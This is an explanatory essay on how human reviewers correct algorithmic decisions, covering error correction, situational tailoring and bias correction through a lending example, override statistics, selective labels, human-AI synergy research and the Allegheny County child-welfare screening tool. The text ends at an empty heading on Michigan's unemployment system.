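# How humans correct algorithmic decisions: factual errors, individual circumstances and bias

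## Three kinds of correction and what each one needs

An algorithmic decision is a score, classification or recommendation that software produces to settle a case or guide the person who settles it. Banks use software to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, and some judges see a computed risk assessment before sentencing. Often a person, called the reviewer, can accept, change or reject the output in an individual case before it takes effect. A decision that departs from the output is an override, whether or not it is a better decision.

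Lawmakers are fond of the arrangement. Three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty government policies that require some human oversight or involvement. They also observe that policymakers rarely spell out what they want the person to do. Their own answer separates three ways in which a reviewer might make an output better:

- Mine-run error correction ("mine-run" means ordinary) deals with outputs that are factually wrong.
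- Situational tailoring deals with outputs that are sound in general but do not fit the particular case.
- Bias correction deals with outputs that may be statistically accurate, given the data, but reflect a systemic pattern that social values reject.

They list eight other reasons for keeping a person involved: to take over when the system fails, give reasons, respect the dignity of the people affected, take the blame, show that somebody did something, slow the process down, preserve a job, and help users deal with the software.

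A reviewer's powers have to match the job. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who only explains the result to an applicant needs to understand how the software reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues remark that a reviewer who is there to take the blame may only need to be present.

### One lender, three faults

Suppose a lender uses software to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within two years, based on income over the past twelve months, existing debts, repayment history and postcode. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume the only possible scores are 4, 20 and 32 percent. The lender refuses anyone at 15 percent or above, and a loan officer reviews the refusals. She is reviewing the files of Adams, Brook and Clarke.

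Adams earns 42,000 a year, but a clerk typed 4,200, so her score was 32 percent instead of 4 percent. The standard for this kind of correction is factual accuracy, and a payslip is enough to establish the right figure. The officer needs access to the payslip and a reason to look at it. Some checking jobs consist entirely of comparing data with its source. In an experiment described by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, participants compared values that an AI had extracted from corporate emissions reports with the tables in those reports.

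Brook took four months of unpaid leave last year to nurse his father. The record correctly shows that his income fell by a third over the twelve months, and people whose income falls that much do default more often. He scored 20 percent. But he has since gone back to full pay in the same job, and the software has no field for that. The officer has what the literature calls private information, a relevant fact available to her but not to the algorithm. To correct the score, she also needs to know that the software has not already counted this fact in some other form, and she needs at least a rough idea of how much it should matter.

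The difference between Adams's case and Brook's is small and depends on what the data field is supposed to contain. If the form had asked for *current* income, Brook's outdated entry would have been wrong, and the officer would have been correcting an error. Crootof and colleagues give a clearer example from medicine. Software that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions and for anyone in a clinic that has no blood. A physician who knows this should question the estimate, although the software has made no mistake about patients in general.

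Clarke's data are right and nothing about her circumstances is unusual. She also scored 20 percent, but would have scored 4 percent with the same file and an address across the river. People in her postcode do default more often, at the rate the software predicts, and most of them belong to one ethnic minority. Whether this is wrong depends on a disputed standard drawn from law or social values. Rereading Clarke's file would not reveal such a fault. The officer would have to see thousands of decisions together, along with the applicants' ethnicity, which the files may not record.

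Crootof and colleagues discuss bias more broadly than their own short definition suggests. Their example is facial recognition, which is less accurate for Black women than for white men. A false match is a factual error that affects one group more often, and a reviewer with both photographs and enough time can sometimes catch it. Clarke's case is harder because the prediction is accurate, so the reviewer has no factual error to find.

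| Correction | What is wrong in the loan example | Standard | What the reviewer must know | Where the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-run error correction | Adams's income lacks a zero | The facts | What the source document contains | In one file, once somebody checks it |
| Situational tailoring | Brook's fall in income is real but over | Fit with this person's circumstances | A relevant fact that the software lacks, and its weight | In one case, but usually outside the file |
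| Bias correction | Clarke's postcode predicts default and tracks ethnicity | Law and social values | The pattern of outcomes by group, and which patterns are unacceptable | Only across many cases |

### When a probability misses

Suppose the lender refuses all 200 applicants with a score of 20 percent. At that risk, we would expect 40 of them to default and 160 to repay if they were given loans. Any of the 160 could come back two years later with a clean record and complain that the software got them wrong. Their complaint is understandable, but a score of 20 percent is compatible with either repayment or default, so one person's outcome can't show that the score was false.

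When Michigan's automated system accused unemployment claimants of fraud, each accusation was about something the claimant had allegedly already done, so it could be factually wrong.

Scores can be tested for calibration. They are calibrated if about 20 percent of the cases scored at 20 percent turn out to have the outcome, and likewise at every other level. If 70 of 200 borrowers scored at 20 percent defaulted, the scores would be much too low. This would be a factual error in the model itself, which a loan officer could not detect from a single file.

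To turn a probability into a yes or a no, the lender also needs a decision threshold, the score at which it starts to refuse applicants. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 score 4 percent, 200 score 20 percent and 100 score 32 percent. If the scores are calibrated, 28, 40 and 32 applicants in these groups will default, or 100 in all. The base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole population, is therefore 10 percent. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false positive, because the software wrongly predicted a default. An accepted applicant who defaults is a false negative.

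| Refuse at | Refused, would default | Refused, would repay (false positives) | Accepted, defaults (false negatives) | Accepted, repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent or above | 72 | 228 | 28 | 672 |
| 30 percent or above | 32 | 68 | 68 | 832 |

At the stricter threshold, three quarters of the people the lender refuses would have repaid, even though every score is perfectly calibrated. Software can therefore produce many false positives without being broken. If the threshold is raised to 30 percent, the lender approves 160 more people who would repay and 40 more who would default. Crootof and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for photographs of skin, where a tool that catches more cancerous lesions will typically also flag more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and one is often much worse than the other. An officer who approves applicants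 scored at 20 percent because she finds the lender too cautious is changing the lender's policy case by case rather than making any of the three corrections.

The base rate matters more than most people expect. If the software were used in a population where only 20 applicants in 1,000 would default, and it caught the same share of defaulters (72 percent) and refused the same share of good payers (about 25 percent) as it did at the 15 percent threshold, it would refuse about 14 defaulters and 248 people who would have repaid. Roughly one in eighteen of the people refused would be a defaulter, compared with about one in four before. The scores, which fitted the old population, would also be too high throughout the new one. These problems would occur even with no data-entry errors and no applicants in unusual circumstances.

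Calibration has limits as a test of quality. If the software gave all 1,000 of the original applicants a score of 10 percent it would be perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. A calibrated group can also hide very different people. Imagine that half of the two hundred applicants at 20 percent have recovered from a temporary loss of income, as Brook has, and default at 8 percent, while the other half default at 32 percent. Together they make forty defaults in two hundred, just as the score predicts. So the score can be right for the group and still be a poor guide to Brook, and an officer who knows which half he belongs to has something real to add. (Whether the two halves do differ like this is an empirical matter. His having a good explanation does not establish it.)

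Calibration does not help Clarke, because people in her postcode who score 20 percent do default at a rate of 20 percent. This accuracy is part of why her case is difficult. Statisticians have proposed several other definitions of fairness, some of which conflict with each other.

### The Fitts list and the MABA-MABA trap

An obvious way to staff these corrections would be to divide the work according to what people and machines are each good at. Machines would check the arithmetic because they are consistent, and people would handle Brook and Clarke because they understand circumstances and values. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Fitts (1951), is a well-known early example of this approach. In it, ten psychologists advised the American authorities on how to share air traffic control between controllers and equipment. They credited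 humans with detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They credited machines with speed and power, routine work, brief storage followed by complete erasure, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

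Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than the nickname suggests. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and some of their entries are now out of date. They also warned that people make poor monitors because long inactivity leaves them bored and inattentive, and that a person who must take over in an emergency needs to have followed the situation beforehand. They concluded that machines should generally monitor humans. A loan officer who watches a stream of mostly sound scores for the occasional bad one is doing the kind of monitoring they advised against. The chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute their conclusion and thought research could settle the question.

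Crootof and colleagues call the modern version of the mistake the MABA-MABA trap. Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to address something algorithms do badly and assume that the human's strengths will simply be added to the machine's. Crootof and colleagues grant that the lists contain some truth, but they object that a person and a machine working together form a new system with its own failures. That system may combine human flexibility with algorithmic speed, but it may just as well combine human slowness and prejudice with algorithmic rigidity.

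One of their examples is the nuclear power station at Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The operators took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but however good their judgment was, they were relying on false information. An instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the core.

Dekker and Woods had already made the theoretical case against such lists in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). They argued that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what describes a job that no longer exists once the machine is in use. They would rather ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" The loan officer is an example. Before the software was introduced, she interviewed applicants, and Brook would have told her about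 his father. Now she sees a file and a score. She can understand his circumstances as well as before, but nobody tells her about them.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list by arguing that it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that people hand a task to a machine when the machine does it better. They regard the list as a theory that explains such choices after the fact, not as a guide to engineering decisions. This is a reasonable defence of Fitts, but it does not support a lawmaker who wants to use the list as a guide. Even if humans in general exercise judgment, a particular officer may not be able to, given the file in front of her and the minutes she has for it.

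### How the corrections affect one another

Dividing the work is harder still because the corrections are not independent. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that greater accuracy can change how a system treats different groups, since it alters who suffers from the remaining errors, and that the change may be hard to predict. They do not pursue the point, but the lender example shows how it can happen. Suppose typing errors have caused 100 wrongful refusals, fifty in a rich district and fifty in a poor one. The officer rechecks a file when the applicant complains, and people in the rich district complain more, so she corrects forty refusals there and ten in the poor district. Every correction is right and wrongful refusals fall by half, but the poor district's share of them rises from half to four fifths.

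Correcting for bias can also make predictions less accurate. If the lender removes the postcode from its software, Clarke may get her loan, but people in her district will then tend to default more often than their scores predict. Tailoring decisions to individual circumstances depends on which applicants get to explain their circumstances to the officer, and on whom she believes.

One loan application can involve all three faults: a mistyped income, a temporary setback and an address in Clarke's postcode. If the officer approves the loan, the lender's log may record only that she overrode a refusal. Two years later the lender will know whether the applicant repaid, but not which fault the officer thought she was correcting.

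## How to tell whether an override improved a decision

When an algorithm answers yes or no, its answer is right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. That gives four possible results.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | Decision stays right | Decision becomes wrong |
| **Algorithm wrong** | Decision stays wrong | Decision becomes right |

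"Right" and "wrong" here describe the decision in hindsight, not the probability behind it. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid is a wrong decision even if the score of 20 percent was sound.

Only overrides change anything. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly reverses. She repairs e·d of all cases and spoils (1 − e)·f of them, so her review changes accuracy by

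e·d − (1 − e)·f

A reviewer can correct most of an algorithm's errors and still lower overall accuracy if she also reverses too many correct decisions. Suppose the algorithm gets 5 percent of 10,000 cases wrong and the reviewer corrects 60 percent of those errors, or 300 of 500. Wrongly reversing 300 of the 9,500 correct decisions, about 3.2 percent, would cancel that gain. If she wrongly reverses 2 percent of the correct decisions, accuracy rises from 95 to 96.1 percent. If she wrongly reverses 5 percent, it falls to 93.25 percent.

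The more accurate an algorithm is, the smaller the share of its correct outputs a reviewer can wrongly override before overall accuracy falls. If the algorithm errs in 20 percent of cases, a reviewer who corrects 60 percent of those errors can wrongly override up to 15 percent of the correct outputs before accuracy falls. If it errs in 1 percent of cases, the same reviewer can wrongly override only about 0.6 percent.

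In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. Her *d* and *f* tend to move together, since a more suspicious reviewer will reverse more correct decisions as well as more wrong ones. Someone who overrides one case in ten at random has a *d* and an *f* of 10 percent each, and lowers our algorithm's accuracy from 95 to 86 percent.

### Unequal costs

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, which can be badly misleading when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts.

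The remedy is to price the two kinds of mistake separately. If a false positive costs *p* and a false negative costs *n*, then

net benefit = p × (false positives removed − false positives added) + n × (false negatives removed − false negatives added)

In the lending example, a threshold of 15 percent leads the lender to refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants. The loan officer approves 60 of them, of whom 48 repay and 12 default. She has removed 48 false positives and added 12 false negatives, so 36 more decisions are right. But if one default costs the lender as much as turning away ten good customers, her overrides cost it the equivalent of 72 good customers (48 − 120 = −72). They pay only if a default costs less than turning away four good customers. Applicants would weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard the choice of a threshold as normative rather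 than empirical.

If all sixty borrowers had scored a 20 percent risk of default, the scores already predicted the 48 repayments. She could have expected the same result from picking sixty people with that score at random. She has moved the lender's threshold for sixty people, and neither the accuracy figure nor the cost figure shows whether she knew anything about them.

### Missing outcomes and omitted payoffs

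To use these formulas, the lender has to know which decisions were wrong, and usually it doesn't. If the officer overrides a refusal, the lender finds out within two years whether the applicant repays. If she lets a refusal stand, or turns down somebody the software approved, the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers, gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant would miss his court date unless the judge releases him.

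If a loan officer is good at choosing whom to approve, the applicants she refuses would have defaulted more often than the approved applicants with the same score, so an analyst can't assume that the two groups would have behaved alike. Suppose the software gives 200 applicants a 20 percent chance of default, and 40 of them would default if all were approved. The officer approves 60 of them because of things they told her, and only five default, or about 8 percent. An analyst who applies that rate to all 200 will expect about 17 defaults instead of 40, and may conclude that the software is far too pessimistic, when in fact the officer chose well. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) treats this as a problem of identification, meaning that if past decision-makers acted on facts missing from the data, the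 recorded outcomes alone cannot establish how well an algorithm would have done.

Even when every outcome is known, the outcomes may not capture everything a decision was meant to achieve. Suppose the officer lends to a village's only grocer because the bank has promised to support rural shops. If he defaults, her override looks like a bad prediction, although she may have seen the risk and accepted it. Economists use the term "omitted payoffs" for aims that the decision-maker pursues but the analyst doesn't measure. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) compared an algorithm with bail judges. For this reason, they argue that turning better predictions into better decisions requires specifying the scope of the payoffs.

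In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. The law allows these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or commit a new crime, which leaves less room for omitted payoffs, or aims that the outcome measure leaves out. The researchers also scored the judges again on missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately, and on a measure weighted by the social cost of each kind of misconduct. A judge who had concentrated on preventing violence should have scored better on the violent-crime measure. The results stayed similar, which makes omitted payoffs a less likely explanation, though this check covers only the aims the researchers thought to measure.

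The recorded outcome can also differ from the real one. Courts have records of arrests, not of offences, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* warns about the errors caused by using such a record to measure the event itself. If police patrol one district more heavily, people released there will be rearrested more often for the same conduct, and a judge's decisions to release them will look worse than they were.

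### Comparison at the same rate

The officer's generosity is the easiest of these complications to remove. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm when it releases the same share of people as she does. A judge who overrides only because she prefers to release more people, or fewer, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. A judge's rate will be lower than the algorithm's if she predicts misconduct better, and higher if she predicts it worse.

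The loan officer's sixty extra approvals bring the total to 760. The software alone would have reached 760 by approving the 700 applicants with a 4 percent risk of default and any sixty of those with a 20 percent risk. We would expect 40 of these 760 to default (28 plus 12), so the officer's approvals need to result in fewer than 40 defaults overall to improve on the software. If only five of her sixty default, the total is 33, and she probably knew something useful. If 22 of them default, the total is 50, and the lender would have done better by choosing the sixty at random from the 20 percent group.

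Holding the approval rate fixed also lets the lender judge the officer's skill without first deciding how much each kind of mistake costs. Because both sides approve 760 people, every default avoided means one more good customer approved, so both kinds of mistake fall together.

The comparison still requires outcomes for everyone the software would have approved at that rate, including people the officer refused. Randomly assigning cases to officers can supply some of these outcomes, because one officer will have approved the kind of person another refused.

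*The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a procedure called contraction, which uses a lenient officer's approvals to compare software with a stricter officer. For example, a lender randomly assigns 1,000 files to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 600 applicants, of whom 24 default, and the lenient one approves 900. The analyst removes the 300 applicants with the highest risk scores from the lenient officer's approvals, which leaves 600, the same number the strict officer approved. If 15 of those 600 default, the software's ranking has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate, on files that differ only by chance. Contraction can only use applicants the most lenient officer approved, and it works best if the software would also have refused most of the 100 people she refused.

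Angelova and colleagues go further by extrapolating, which they do in three steps:

1. They take all defendants at or below a certain risk score and look at how each judge treated them. Suppose one judge released 70 percent of this group and 10 percent of those released got into trouble, a second released 80 percent with 11 percent in trouble, and a third released 90 percent with 12 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 13 percent for an imaginary judge who releases everyone. That is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released exactly this group. (The numbers are made up for illustration.)
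2. They repeat the exercise for many risk scores, so that every real judge has an algorithmic counterpart with the same release rate.
3. They count how many judges have higher or lower misconduct rates than their counterparts, after allowing for sampling error.

The method does not assume that judges are equally skilled, as more conventional methods in effect do. It does depend on the last stretch of the line, where there are no observations. The researchers therefore tried straight lines, locally fitted lines, and a cautious version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and bounds the rest. All three gave similar results, with about nine in ten judges doing worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is much more convincing than counting overrides that turned out badly, but it measures each judge's average performance and cannot identify which individual overrides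 were mistakes.

### Randomising what the judge sees

A court can also run an experiment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe one in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores in real criminal cases. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout with the arrestee's risk scores and a recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In all cases, the judge had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family.

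Because the printouts were assigned at random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the printout. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge's decisions and what the arrestees did afterwards differed little overall between the groups.

A trial of this kind measures how advice affects a judge's decisions, not whether her overrides are right. The trial randomized whether she saw the scores, but she chose the bail conditions, so nobody knows how an arrestee would have behaved under other conditions. To estimate how many decisions were needlessly harsh, Imai and colleagues had to infer how many arrestees would have stayed out of trouble under harsh or lenient conditions alike. This required an assumption about what else the judge knew, and they tested how much their findings depended on it.

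Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that such trials treat every case as separate, although the same judge decides them one after another. By their account, the Wisconsin trial involved only one judge, who saw scores in about half the cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore scores that appear only half the time but follow them if they came with every case. Raji and Liu also model a judge who responds less as the number of high-risk warnings grows, and one who loses trust after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In all these models, the effect measured in the trial differs from the effect of full adoption.

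Mathematics and simulations based on the Wisconsin data show that this distortion is possible, but not that it happened there. A better design would randomise both judges and cases, so that some judges see scores in a small share of their cases and others in most or all. That requires many judges, and a single county may not have enough.

### Better than the person, the algorithm or both?

People who claim that human review "works" may be comparing a person to an algorithm, a person who has the algorithm's advice to one who doesn't, or the person and algorithm together to whichever of them does better alone. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

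*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and classify pictures of birds in another.

| Task | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Pair | Pair against person | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
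| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

With the hotel reviews, the algorithm's advice helped people a great deal, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. The formula e·d − (1 − e)·f measures this difference. If the participants corrected half of the algorithm's errors, they must also have wrongly overridden about 24 percent of its correct answers to end up four percentage points less accurate than the algorithm.

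Vaccaro and colleagues call it human augmentation when a person and an algorithm together perform better than the person alone, and human-AI synergy when they perform better than either one alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person, the algorithm and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

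| Comparison | *g* | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the algorithm alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

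The last two rows matter most for review. An organisation often buys an algorithm because it expects the algorithm to predict better than its staff, and adding a person tended to lower performance when the algorithm was better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust themselves.

However, the results behind the average vary greatly, and the experiments may not resemble real workplaces. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. In tasks such as the hotel reviews, the person and the algorithm judged the same item, which had a known correct answer. We can learn little from such a test about a reviewer with Brook's private information, and nothing about Clarke's complaint.

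Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 studies and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. Synergy was −0.17 without this feedback and +0.12 with it, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger where the algorithm also explained its outputs, with synergy of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain these results.

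If Berger and colleagues are right, selective labels harm the reviewer as well as the analyst. A loan officer, for example, waits two years to learn whether the people she approved repaid their loans, and never learns whether those she refused would have.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The direction of the second result is more trustworthy than its exact size, because it rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, as most studies never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each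 stage.

### What to measure for each correction

The lender can judge the override in Adams's case without these methods, by checking her payslip to see whether the officer was right to change 4,200 to 42,000. The answer would be the same even if Adams defaulted next year. Selective labels are not a problem either, because the lender can check the income of people it refused. To estimate *d* and *f* for typing errors, it can compare a random sample of files, including ones the officer didn't change, with their source documents.

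To judge the override for Brook, the lender needs the later outcomes of many loans. One repayment proves very little, since most people who score 20 percent repay. The lender would have to group overrides that officers made for similar reasons, such as a temporary loss of income that has ended, and compare the default rate on those loans with the rate among applicants the software would have approved instead. This only works if officers write down their reasons before anyone knows how the loan turned out.

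Repayment records can't settle Clarke's case, because the prediction about her postcode is accurate. Someone with the authority must first decide which differences between groups are unacceptable, and how much accuracy the lender should give up to reduce them. An auditor can then count approvals and mistakes by group, with and without the overrides. Facts can't replace that decision. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people label data for machine learning, found that factual labels differ from judgments about whether something breaks a norm. Two auditors with the same figures but different standards could reasonably disagree about whether the officer's overrides had improved the lender's decisions.

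## Catching outputs that are factually wrong

The loan officer can correct Adams's mistyped income as soon as she opens the payslip, but knowing which files to check is harder. Suppose the lender has 10,000 files, 100 of them contain a typing error, and checking each file against its payslip takes five minutes. Checking them all takes 833 hours, or more than eight hours for each error found. Now suppose software first picks out 300 files with unlikely incomes, such as 4,200 a year for a full-time nurse, and these include 80 of the errors. The officer can find those 80 in 25 hours. She misses the other 20 because the mistyped incomes look ordinary, such as 24,000 instead of 42,000.

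Typing errors are only one kind of factual error. What a reviewer could notice, and how much work it takes her to check, depend on where the error came from.

| Origin | Example | What could reveal it | What checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | A query returns zero earlier reports about a family that has had six | The original record, or a value that doesn't fit the rest of the case | Opening a second source for many cases that turn out to be fine |
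| Faulty software or rule | A quarter's wages spread evenly over thirteen weeks | Weekly pay records, or many mistakes with the same cause | Collecting cases, and reaching somebody who can change the rule |
| Mistaken identity | A face search returns a lookalike | Evidence that doesn't depend on the photographs, such as an alibi | An investigation |
| Invented content | A legal brief cites a case that doesn't exist | Looking the case up | Little for a missing source, much more for a real source that the text misreports |

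### Wrong inputs in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence on how reviewers handle wrong inputs comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of possible neglect or maltreatment needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from government records into one score. The records cover earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.

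The version in use at the time worked in four steps:

1. For each child in the report, one model estimated the probability that the authorities would later place the child outside the home. A second estimated the probability of another call about the child.
2. The tool converted each probability into a number from 1 to 20, according to which twentieth of the risk distribution it fell into.
3. The screener saw a single number, the highest from either model for any child in the report. If one child scored 15 for another call and 17 for placement, and no sibling scored higher, she saw 17.
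4. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, a screener could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county then found that when the tool looked up a family's history, some queries wrongly returned zero, so the models calculated risk as if events on record had never happened. (Some inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, for example because staff later identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.) Because the county was open about the problem, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to study, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, how trained staff respond to wrong scores about real children, which no experiment could ethically introduce.

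For each call, the researchers had the score the tool displayed and could calculate the correct one, meaning the score the model would produce from the right inputs, which is not necessarily the truth about the child. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 referrals (the county's term for these reports) from January 2015 to December 2017.

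Screeners responded to the tool. Among cases the tool would have flagged with correct inputs, they sent 58 percent to investigation before August 2016 and 71 percent afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent. But they often did not follow the output they saw.

| Displayed to the screener | Result from correct inputs | Sent to investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
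| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag (all cases) | Flag or no flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag (wrong ones only) | No flag | 57% |

Screeners overrode 34 percent of all displayed flags and 43 percent of the wrong ones. Across the whole range of scores, their decisions tracked the correct score, which they had not seen, better than the displayed one. When a case deserved a flag, they were about equally likely to send it to investigation whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than twelve points too low.

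The study doesn't show that screeners spotted the faulty scores, and they didn't know about the glitch. Take two families with a displayed score of 13, one of which should have scored 18. That family's records contain more signs of danger, so a screener who reads them will worry more about it. Even a screener who ignored the scores altogether would have produced the same gap. The study does show that a low score generally didn't stop screeners from acting on what they had read and heard, which may protect children just as well as spotting the errors would.

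The investigations support the screeners' judgment. Among the families visited who had displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in a 2024 summary of research on the tool that investigators never see the score, so a social worker's decision is a reasonably independent check. The check is partial because nobody visited the families that screeners turned away.

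### What the screeners could see

Two sources of information helped screeners. The first was the call itself, including the details of the allegation, the caller's tone and any background noise. This was private information, because none of it went into the score. The second was the county's databases, which screeners could access directly and where the family's history was still correct. Those records weren't private information, because the tool was supposed to have them too, but the screeners' access happened to bypass the broken query.

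The screeners also had time to use both. A call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report, and the score appeared only after the screener had entered the case information. Many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting the raw records.

The tool displayed a score without an explanation or any of the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs could have either helped or hindered screeners in catching errors. A screener who saw "previous referrals: 0" for a family she knew might have exposed the glitch within days. But a neat list of inputs might also have persuaded her that she didn't need to open the original records, and she would then have missed more errors.

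### What the later papers add

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the question with 12,680 referrals from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from after. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of the later cases, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent. Most errors were small, and only 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. But of the 2,849 cases that should have carried a mandatory flag, 1,958 did not, while 41 cases carried one they should not have.

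With only about 41 wrong flags, the difference reported earlier between the investigation rate for wrong flags (57 percent) and for all flagged cases (66 percent) could easily be due to chance.

The longer paper compares cases with the same correct score, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Screeners were more likely to investigate cases whose displayed score was too low than cases scored correctly, with odds about 70 percent higher. If the low scores had misled them, they would have been less likely to investigate. Social workers were also more likely to offer the families in these cases services or reopen an old case.

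The glitch did not affect cases at random, which may explain this slightly odd result. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case, and they think the underestimated cases were riskier than their correct scores suggested. The low scores may therefore still have done some harm, since the data can't rule out that screeners would have investigated even more of these families if they had seen the correct scores.

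Scores that were too high are harder to interpret. Screeners investigated these cases slightly more often than correctly scored ones, but social workers found them no less in need of help. Wrong flags are more worrying because they roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and those investigations less often led to services. Because there were so few cases, neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. They regard the pattern as a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The flag was also the only output that screeners needed permission to override.

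In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found no sign that experience affected how well screeners caught scores that were too low. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, with 16 junior ones, who started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff. At the same displayed score, and with similar case characteristics, an underestimated case without a flag was more likely to go to investigation than a correctly scored one. The difference was 14 percentage points for senior screeners and temporary staff, and 15 for junior screeners.

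The juniors' decisions did follow the score a little more closely. Their investigation rate rose by 1.1 points for each extra point on the displayed score, compared with 0.8 points for senior screeners. But the juniors worked in the same office as the seniors and used the same databases. I would not take the result as evidence that a new recruit without those databases, or without colleagues who knew how to read them, would do as well.

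The county has since changed the tool. According to the county's 2024 summary, the software now preselects "investigate" for some high-scoring reports and "do not investigate" for low-scoring ones in which every child is at least seven. Supervisors can reverse either default and regularly do. But screeners corrected low scores before those scores came with a default, and they may not correct them as well now.

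The screeners' corrections also left the glitch in place, and it lasted about two and a half years, until February 2019. During that time, screeners made sensible decisions about individual families without knowing that anything was wrong.

### Wrong rules in Michigan

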